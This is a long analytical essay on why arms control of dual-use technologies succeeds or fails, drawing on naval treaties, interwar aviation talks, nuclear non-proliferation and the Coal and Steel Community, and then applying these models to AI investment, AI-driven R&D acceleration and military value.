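Spies and satellites may not provide so high a τ, but inspectors might. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, then in this model some level of inspection would support an agreement however strong the temptation to cheat. But an inspector looking for a forbidden cruiser also sees the dockyard's defences, its stocks of shells and the other ships under repair. The inspecting state could use that knowledge to attack or to arm more effectively. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security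 trade-off. No agreement is possible if deterring one side from cheating requires more openness than the other side can be trusted not to exploit.

Iraq shows how severe the trade-off can be. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but the United States wanted proof. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job included concealing the programmes. Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from the coups the United States was trying to encourage. The CIA had already placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

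Inspections can also expose a country's weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on aircraft and armies as well as on warships. They thought they could count battleships without inspectors, but a limit on air forces needed inspectors because aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military orders. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how depleted Britain's stocks of war material were. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried about what Japan would learn of American defences in the Philippines. The powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies.

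Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off with better inspection equipment. In the 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. It later devised a factory-gate sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three sets of rivalries that together account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore a common obstacle, but these cases don't show how many of the races would have ended without it. In Iraq, the United States also wanted a different government, so even complete proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it.

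### Which technologies are easiest to limit?

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties matter most. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell an asset's military uses from its civilian ones. Distinguishability is high if the military and civilian versions look different, come from separate design and production lines, operate in different places, and take a long time to convert. When it is low, a government needs closer inspection to be sure its rival is complying.

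The other property is integration, how widely an asset is spread through a state's armed forces and civilian economy. Cheap assets with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Integration makes inspection more damaging, because an inspector checking one thing sees many others. An inspector at a drone factory, for example, might learn how other military drones work, which buildings to bomb in a war and how a commercial rival makes its batteries.

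Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Several of these changed character over time, so the data cover 29 episodes:

| Type of technology | Examples | Episodes | Episodes with any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery | 16 | 16 |
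| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970 | 5 | 1 |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they looked less like space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missile and space programmes. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

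Coe and Vaynman attribute that change to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the rockets. The rockets seem the better explanation. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but could not distinguish the civilian programme from the military one. In 1971 it could, and in a report that year it attributed this to physical differences between the rockets, though it still had to be able to see those differences.

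Satellites became harder to limit as their uses grew. In the 1960s, military and scientific satellites looked different and had few uses. During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it, and could therefore also sabotage it. When the two governments tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify this. By then, satellites also served conventional forces and many civilian industries. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for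 arms control, where states need close inspection to verify an agreement but the inspection would reveal too much.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector in one learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Many states have therefore accepted intrusive inspections. Inspecting a shipyard would reveal many secrets, but heavy guns and armour are hard to mistake for anything on a cargo ship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors.

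Vaynman and Volpe expected only modest prospects for agreements on technologies with many uses, even when the technologies were easy to distinguish. In the data, every distinguishable technology came under some agreement, although in three cases the victors in a war imposed it on the losers. Only 4 of the 11 episodes involving hard-to-distinguish technologies produced an agreement. Distinguishability therefore seems to determine whether states reach an agreement, and integration seems to affect mainly how they monitor it.

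These counts warrant some caution. A technology counts as limited if any agreement covered it at any point in the episode, so a few naval treaties are enough for the whole period from 1869 to 2020 to count as a success. The researchers also coded the cases themselves, and at least one of their choices affects the result. They code both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place chemical technology among the technologies with few uses and biotechnology in the dead zone. The chemical treaty has intrusive inspections, while the biotechnology treaty has no verification system. If both technologies belonged in the dead zone, it would contain two agreements in six episodes, and one of them would have the kind of inspections that the theory rules out.

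### Does dual use always defeat arms control?

Vaynman and Volpe answer this common claim by pointing out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. Ships, aircraft, rockets and reactors all have peaceful uses, and states have limited the military versions of each. Politics matters as well as technology. According to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, a change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that helps adversaries reach an agreement.

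The reply is convincing for weapons that have civilian counterparts, but less so for the productive assets themselves, because most of these agreements restrict the finished weapon and not the industry behind it. The data also leave out anything that cannot be a weapon or carry one. In the appendix to their article, Vaynman and Volpe list examples of these exclusions, including railways, semiconductors, combustion engines and high-performance computers. They code all four as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and they know of no agreement or serious proposal to limit them.

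Including these technologies would have made agreements look much rarer in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because states gain little from restraint in such assets, and competition may even leave both sides better off. In the repeated game, this means p is close to or above 1. Two governments with a p of 1.2 would not want a limit even if each could see everything the other built. It would therefore be a mistake to blame poor verification for the lack of railway treaties before 1914, because states may have had very little to gain from one.

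After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the manufacture of war material and the means of producing it, though only in defeated Germany. Allied inspectors had to separate machinery for making weapons from machinery for general use. Germany had some 7,000 factories. Many could make both military and civilian goods, and the inspectors found that many of the machines could too. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery while claiming to do railway work. The Germans also argued that they needed the factories to pay reparations, so the victors had a financial interest in keeping them open.

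For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting the use of an asset instead of its possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for chemical and biological weapons by restricting their use in battle. The approach suits productive assets because it doesn't reduce civilian output. Two neighbours could keep all their railways and agree not to gather troop trains near the border. But each side would learn of a violation only when it happened, and the railways would let the violator move troops quickly. The danger is a breakout, in which a state moves from permitted activity to prohibited capability before the other side can respond.

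### Does it matter who controls the factory?

The same computer factory may look harmless in one country and threatening in another. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that how easily outsiders can distinguish civilian from military uses depends on a country's political economy as well as its technology. They will find it harder to trust a civilian label if the state can tell private firms what to do, or if the country's civilian and military industries work closely together.

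Kot tests this on American export controls. From the 1990s the United States generally let its companies sell dual-use goods to civilian buyers in China but refused sales that would directly strengthen the army. Chinese reforms made the distinction between civilian and military buyers more believable by giving managers more independence and private business more room. Xi Jinping's policy of "military-civil fusion", which draws civilian firms into defence work, made it less believable. The United States restricts exports to foreign organisations on its Entity List, and the number of Chinese organisations listed for supporting military uses rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. By October 2022 the United States had also imposed export controls on advanced chips for all buyers in China.

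A foreign official might not know which civilian firms do military work. Kot reports that, according to official Chinese sources, fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. Kot also reports closer ties in AI, where private technology companies made up 61 per cent of the known suppliers in a sample of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts from 2020.

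The sequence of events fits Kot's argument, but distrust of China could explain much of it. In the 1980s, when the Chinese state controlled far more of the economy, the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because it wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Kot also cites research finding that the United States blends public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does. Close ties between business and the army probably alarm outsiders mainly when they already see the country as a rival. Export controls are also an imperfect measure of that alarm. The main official reason for restricting the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 was that it had broken sanctions on Iran, and the decision also put pressure on China in trade talks. Kot accepts that a single case cannot settle the matter.

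Each side's suspicion can also increase the other's. *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) describes a spiral in which rival states draw their own firms into intelligence and security work, and each responds to the other by cutting economic ties. If this continues, each country will have fewer firms that the other can safely treat as civilian.

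### How can a state show that its intentions are peaceful?

A government can make its civilian work easier to recognise by capping its capacity and admitting inspectors, relying on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, or leaving a plant exposed to attack. These steps are persuasive only if a government that secretly wanted weapons would lose too much by copying them.

West Germany faced this choice during negotiations over the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal the secrets of its nuclear industry. But they also saw that inspections would give the Soviets less reason to attack by confirming that West Germany was not building a bomb. A country with peaceful aims can gain more from inspections than it loses to industrial espionage.

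New technology may make limits on dual-use assets easier or harder to verify. An inspector can learn less from a workshop full of 3D printers than from one with moulds and tools made for a particular part, because the same printer can make almost anything. But the printers could keep digital records of everything they have made, which the owner could show to an inspector.

Limiting a productive asset to reassure a rival often reduces civilian output. A government could leave a gap in its railways at the frontier, or change the gauge there, to show that it does not plan to send an army across. Merchants would then have to unload every shipment at the border.

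## Which agreements have limited dual-use assets, and how did they fare?

Leaving a gap in a railway reduces trade, so governments have looked for less economically harmful ways to restrain dual-use assets. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their warships but not their shipyards. In 1932 a conference at Geneva tried to control airliners as well as bombers. In 1951 six European countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Nuclear treaties let states keep civilian plants if they admit inspectors.

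### Was it enough to limit the warships?

After the First World War the United States and Japan both planned much larger navies, although politicians in each country objected to the cost. In February 1922 they signed a treaty at Washington with Britain, France and Italy that capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers. These are the limits in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

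| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, banned starting any for ten years. The opening American proposal would have scrapped 15 American ships under construction or newly launched. That alone would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

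Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in return for a freeze on bases. The three Pacific powers agreed not to build new fortifications or enlarge naval repair facilities on many of their islands. This was the treaty's only restriction on dockyards, and it did not apply to those at home.

The Washington Naval Treaty did not restrict shipyards, which left countries two ways around its limits. A country could build a warship for a foreign customer and seize it when war broke out, as Britain had done with two Turkish battleships in 1914. The treaty therefore applied the same size limits to warships built for non-signatories, and forbade any signatory at war from using them. A country could also build merchant ships that its navy could quickly arm. Article XIV banned peacetime preparation for this, except strengthening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. A merchant ship with such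 guns could fight off a submarine or stop a cargo ship, but it was little use against a battleship with 16-inch guns.

Each navy had to tell the others when it started a replacement ship, how large the ship was and when it was finished. There were no inspections. A capital ship took two or three years to build, and a country had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty. Its rivals therefore had nearly as long to respond as it needed to complete its first new battleship.

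The five powers broadly kept to the totals, although some understated the size of individual ships. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty capped each one at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number. The National WWII Museum writes that later conferences failed to reach any meaningful agreement, which seems too harsh on the London treaty of 1930. That treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, took nine more capital ships out of service and capped most submarines at 2,000 tons each. It also extended the 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier to include carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which had been unlimited.

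The treaties ended for political reasons. The Depression hit Japan hard, and officers who wanted a fleet closer in size to the American and British ones gained influence over its navy. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington treaty, which lapsed two years later.

Merchant ships played no part in that collapse, but they soon added substantially to Japan's fleet. In 1938 the navy agreed to pay 60 per cent of the cost of two luxury liners if their builders designed them for conversion to aircraft carriers, with stronger main decks and more height between decks. Haze Gray, a naval history site, describes them as part of a "Shadow Program". The navy bought both unfinished ships in February 1941 and commissioned the first as the carrier *Jun'yō* 15 months later. Together they displaced about 47,500 tons, equal to 59 per cent of the carrier tonnage the Washington treaty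 had allowed Japan. They were slow for carriers and had little armour, but each could carry about 50 aircraft.

The liners broke no treaty that applied to Japan, which had not joined the one that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936. Had the Washington treaty still applied, the preparations would have breached Article XIV, and the finished carriers would have counted towards Japan's limit. But other governments would have struggled to prove a breach before the conversion began, because the extra height between decks might have been for the passengers' comfort. Japan had also laid down naval support ships in 1934 and 1935, while the treaties still applied, that were designed to allow later conversion to carriers. Limiting warships but not the shipbuilding industry worked well for battleships, which no liner could replace, but less well for carriers.

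### Why couldn't the Geneva conference abolish the bomber?

An airliner seemed much closer to a bomber than a cargo ship was to a battleship. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Many people in Britain feared a "knock-out blow", in which hundreds or thousands of bombers would attack London and other cities and force the country to surrender within weeks. In the same speech, Baldwin spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control (Holman 2009, *World police for world peace*).

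Abolishing bombers would have made airliners more important militarily. Suppose two countries have 1,000 bombers each, one has 50 airliners and the other 20, and a converted airliner is worth half a bomber. If both convert all their airliners, the usual contest function gives the first country a share of 50.4 per cent. If both have already scrapped their bombers, the same conversion gives it 71 per cent. A small civilian reserve hardly matters under a cap like the one in the Washington treaty, which leaves many weapons in place, but it can be decisive under a complete ban.

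The British airpower writer P. R. C. Groves pointed out this danger in 1922, when Britain's airlines were weaker than their rivals on the Continent. He also wanted the government to subsidise civil aviation as the basis for a wartime bomber fleet, which an agreement would have had to prevent.

At the Geneva disarmament conference in April 1932, France proposed letting only international bodies own transport aircraft above a certain weight. Under the plan, described in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), every country in Europe would belong to the same body, and international companies would fly the routes with pilots from all the member states. The League could requisition the aircraft at any time, but governments would promise not to do so. Smaller aircraft could still be nationally owned.

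Besides offering security, the plan would reduce duplicate routes and subsidies, and members would share the orders for new aircraft so that each could keep some of its aircraft industry. But the memorandum left the weight limit blank. It also left the airfields to their national owners, so a government willing to break its promise could have seized every aircraft on its soil.

In July 1932 the conference resolved to abolish all bombing from the air if it could agree on limits for military aircraft and an international regime for larger civil aircraft. By October it had made little progress. Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, noted that delegates had failed to agree which air weapons were offensive. The subcommittee on civil aviation had drafted rules on aircraft, crews and subsidies, but still had to work out how to supervise them.

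Countries outside Europe were less threatened by their neighbours' airliners, and controls would have hurt them more. In February 1933 the American delegate called the proposed control "neither feasible nor desirable" for the United States, according to the wire report *Regulation of Aviation*. Two months later Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States declared international control unacceptable outside Europe, the foreign secretary told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1934). A purely European scheme might still have been worth having, since no airliner of the time could carry a useful load of bombs across the Atlantic.

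Britain wanted international control of aviation, but Baldwin told Parliament in March 1933 that it must not hamper "the fullest development of aviation" (Hansard, 1933). That month Britain presented a draft treaty that would ban bombing except "for police purposes in certain outlying regions", which in practice meant parts of its empire. The Wairarapa Daily Times' *Disarmament* (1933) reported that a permanent commission would plan the abolition of military aircraft, provided that civil aviation was effectively supervised. The conference's Air Commission met the day after Britain submitted the draft, but had not met again three years later, according to Hansard (1936).

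The World Disarmament Conference probably failed mainly because of disputes over French security and German equality, rather than civil aviation. *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies 2004) reports that France would not disarm without security guarantees, which Britain and the United States refused to give. Even a perfect way to tell airliners from bombers would not have resolved that dispute. Germany demanded equal rights, walked out in July 1932, returned, and left for good in October 1933. French intelligence already knew that Germany was training military pilots in the Soviet Union.

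The French plan may not have been sincere, either. Davies quotes Louis Aubert, one of the men behind it, who privately called its central idea of joint action against aggressors "unreal" except as a tactic. Davies nevertheless argues that France later made more concessions than any other great power.

In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, who had assisted the conference's president, published a plan for the League to act as guarantor. Once states had disbanded their air forces, the League would keep 1,000 fighters of its own at bases in smaller countries such as Sweden. This would cost up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on air forces. The plan relied on the reasonable assumption that fighters were far better than converted airliners. Germany used converted Junkers transports as bombers early in the Spanish Civil War, but soon replaced them with purpose-built aircraft.

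The political objection was harder to answer. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, argued that the League of Nations would have to become a "super-State" before it could command an air force. Governments that would not promise to defend France were unlikely to give the League an air force that could be used to defend it.

### Can inspectors keep a power station from becoming a bomb programme?

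After the Second World War, reformers applied similar ideas to nuclear technology. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) traces British and American plans for international control from aviation in the 1920s to atomic energy in the 1940s.

The most ambitious attempt was the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the panel that wrote it. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because the same plants and materials serve both reactors and bombs. The panel proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. States could keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors.

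International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Inspectors who found an enrichment plant in national hands would not have had to work out its purpose, because no state would have been allowed to run one. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. If a government had seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would have had a clear warning and plants on their own territory to use in response.

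Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. That would have ended the American monopoly with no assurance of Soviet compliance. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their mines and give up work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

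The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left civilian nuclear industries under national control. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. The five members that already had nuclear weapons kept them, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

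A state can therefore come close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Breakout time measures how close, and here means the time the state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. For uranium, the agency's benchmark for that amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The agency aims to detect within about a month the diversion of material that is ready for use in a bomb.

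Breakout can be quick because most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. The table applies the standard formula for enrichment work to a plant with an annual capacity of 5,000 separative work units, the usual measure of that work. The calculation assumes that a bomb needs uranium enriched to 90 per cent and that the plant's waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb (kg) | Share of the work still to do (%) | Time to finish |
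|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,070 | 100 | 13 months |
| Power-reactor fuel (3.67%) | 740 | 36 | 4.6 months |
| Research-reactor fuel (20%) | 127 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 42 | 2 | 9 days |

A country that enriches fuel for its power stations has already done nearly two-thirds of the work needed to produce the material for a bomb. That share does not count rearranging the machines or building the weapon.

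The 2015 agreement with Iran limited both machines and material for this reason. Iran could enrich with at most 5,060 centrifuges, which had roughly the capacity assumed in the table, and keep at most about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, about a quarter of the amount needed for one bomb. American officials estimated that the limits raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, Iran kept an enrichment industry and gained relief from sanctions.

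The technical limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked as intended for as long as both Iran and the United States wanted to keep them. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

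Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, although about thirty countries run nuclear power stations. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Safeguards have also missed important violations. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A protocol agreed in 1997 gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

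Many members of the treaty never wanted nuclear weapons, so it can't be credited with every case of restraint. South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons, but gave up largely under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. The economics of enrichment helped too. A country with only a few reactors can usually buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it, so an enrichment plant of its own has a low civilian yield, θ. Such a country therefore loses little by giving up enrichment, the most dangerous part of the industry, as long as it trusts its suppliers.

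### Did pooling coal and steel keep France and Germany at peace?

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952.

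Pooling left the ownership of the mines and mills unchanged. The members removed tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves. The High Authority could tax output, lend money, require firms to report large investments, and fine them for breaking its rules on prices and cartels. In normal times, nothing limited how much steel a country made or stopped it from turning the steel into tanks.

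The European Coal and Steel Community replaced much harsher controls on West Germany. The occupying powers had capped West German steel output at 11.1 million tonnes a year, and an international authority could decide how much Ruhr coal Germany exported. By 1950 West German mills had reached the cap, and the United States wanted German industry to recover. France was unlikely to keep the cap much longer, and its own mills needed coke from the Ruhr. The Schuman plan for the Community freed West Germany from restrictions that applied to it alone. It also gave France equal access to German coal and let it see what German firms were planning to build.

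The European Coal and Steel Community partly solved the commitment problem in bargaining models, where a declining state fears how its rival will behave after growing stronger. West Germany could not guarantee its future intentions, but it could agree to recover under rules that also bound France. In 1950 West Germany made about 12 million tonnes of steel and France about 9 million. By 1960 the figures were 34 million and 17 million, partly because the Saar had returned to Germany, but French leaders did not treat the wider gap as a military threat.

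Still, "materially impossible" was an exaggeration. Each country's mills were on its own soil, and its government could have taken them over in a day. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked the member governments to approve production quotas, and they refused. Since the High Authority could not limit coal production in a slump, it could hardly have stopped a mobilisation, though it might have given France some warning.

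American protection and the Soviet threat probably explain more of the peace than the Community does. American troops were in West Germany before the Community existed, and the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 had already committed the United States to defend France. West Germany had no army of its own until 1955, and it needed its western neighbours against the Soviet Union. Britain, Denmark and Norway stayed at peace with West Germany too, although Britain and Denmark did not join the Community until 1973 and Norway never joined.

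Greece and Turkey also had American protection and a common enemy, but no comparable community. They avoided a full-scale war but came close in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus, and again in later crises. An outside protector seems able to prevent a war between two rivals without reconciling them. The comparison is imperfect because Cyprus was a harder dispute than any that France and West Germany still had. Those two countries settled their main territorial dispute, over the Saar, in 1956.

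The American guarantee also made pooling less risky for France. France was willing to pool steel, but for soldiers it preferred the alliance. In 1954 its parliament rejected a plan for a common European army, and West Germany joined NATO the next year after promising not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Community probably contributed most by making German recovery acceptable to France, which removed a quarrel that could have divided the alliance.

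### Which conditions recur?

| Proposal or agreement | Could outsiders separate the military part? | Time needed to break out | What members gained | Who could protect a member if another cheated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Yes for battleships, less so for carriers | 2–3 years for a battleship | Lower naval spending, a freeze on Pacific bases | Nobody outside the treaty | Lasted until 1936 |
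| Geneva aviation plans | Not reliably | Short, in the view of many delegates | Fewer subsidies and duplicate routes | Nobody | No agreement |
| Atomic plan of 1946 | Only through international ownership | Long enough for a warning | Access to nuclear energy | Nobody | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly, with inspectors | Days to years | Reactors and fuel, fewer nuclear rivals | The superpowers, for their allies | Mostly kept |
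| Coal and Steel Community | No | No limit to break | Coal, markets, an end to controls on Germany | The United States | Lasted until 2002 |

These cases suggest that an outside guarantor and a weapon that is easy to separate from civilian assets can partly replace each other, though five cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one condition. The Washington powers managed without a guarantor because battleships were easy to recognise and slow to build, so a country that kept its word had time to catch up with one that did not. France and West Germany did not try to separate military from civilian steel, and did not need to because American troops backed the arrangement. The Geneva delegates and the atomic negotiators of 1946 had neither a weapon they could easily separate nor a guarantor that both sides trusted.

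Every proposal offered its members some gain, including the two that failed, so shared gains are not enough to secure an agreement. They seem to matter more for how long an agreement lasts. Members of the Coal and Steel Community benefited every year, so they had a reason to stay even when they no longer feared each other. The Washington treaty saved money, but Japan's navy came to value a larger fleet more than the savings.

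A slow breakout helps only if other states use the time to respond. Japan's notice gave its rivals two years to prepare. In 1992, 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, inspectors found discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead, partly because a war could have destroyed Seoul.

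## How well do these models describe competition in AI?

Most of the quantities in the earlier models have a counterpart in AI. Customers pay for AI, so it has a civilian return. Its owners reinvest in more of it (measured by ρ for railways), and governments watch what their rivals build (measured by k). By late 2026 there was good evidence on investment and some on whether AI speeds up its own development, but very little on k.

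### Do AI's earnings pay for its expansion?

The revenue of the leading AI developers has grown faster each year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. More revenue buys more computing power, the loop that ρ describes.

Investment in AI has grown faster than the earnings available to pay for it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the combined capital investment of five American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Lenders and outside investors are covering a growing share of the cost. The build-up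 therefore depends on expected profits as well as actual ones, and could slow abruptly, as French railway building did after the crash of 1882.

Data centres also wear out much faster than railways. About two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus is computing equipment, and the rest is buildings and power. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 25, the whole campus wears out at nearly 15 per cent a year. The railway in the earlier example wore out at 3 per cent, so reinvested profits of 4 per cent were enough to keep the race going. A data centre would need about four times as much to replace what wears out.

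The data-centre boom has had a small effect on the wider economy so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that it had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 per cent together with the stock market boom that came with it. Data-centre spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American output.

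Those figures measure only the demand created by building data centres, whereas the civilian yield, θ, depends on what the computers do once they are running. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects on productivity, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

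θ also depends on what the same resources would have produced elsewhere. American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, which may be partly crowding out. The current yield could therefore be well below 1. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge, points out that electricity took decades to raise productivity. That is some comfort, but a railway can wait decades for its traffic and a chip can't.

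### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

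METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have risen only to about 1.2 without that help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

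This is a real feedback loop, and much stronger than anything in the railway case. But it leads to runaway progress only if each improvement speeds up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research, and we can't tell from a single doubling whether it does.

The finding also does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors, who can use AI in their own research. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration was 1.4 times. That may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

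Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Companies thus face the same transparency-security trade-off as states. A foreign government sees less than METR did, and in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, rivals build more when they cannot see each other's stocks.

### How much military strength does AI add?

Armed forces already use specialised AI to recognise images and to guide weapons in the last phase of an attack. General-purpose models are harder to assess. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares private AI spending with military research budgets. The US Department of Defense planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, roughly a third of what the five technology companies invested that year.

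This spending is a poor measure of military strength, because most of it bought general computing capacity, which helps an army only if it can change how it plans, trains and fights. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process". Pruet and colleagues also write that the vast output of America's AI chips had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models weren't capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them.

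It is unclear whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. How capability grows with resources affects the risk of war. If it grows gradually, the trailing country has little reason to attack. If it jumps at some threshold, the trailing country may prefer to strike before its rival gets there, as in Powell's model of sudden shifts in power.

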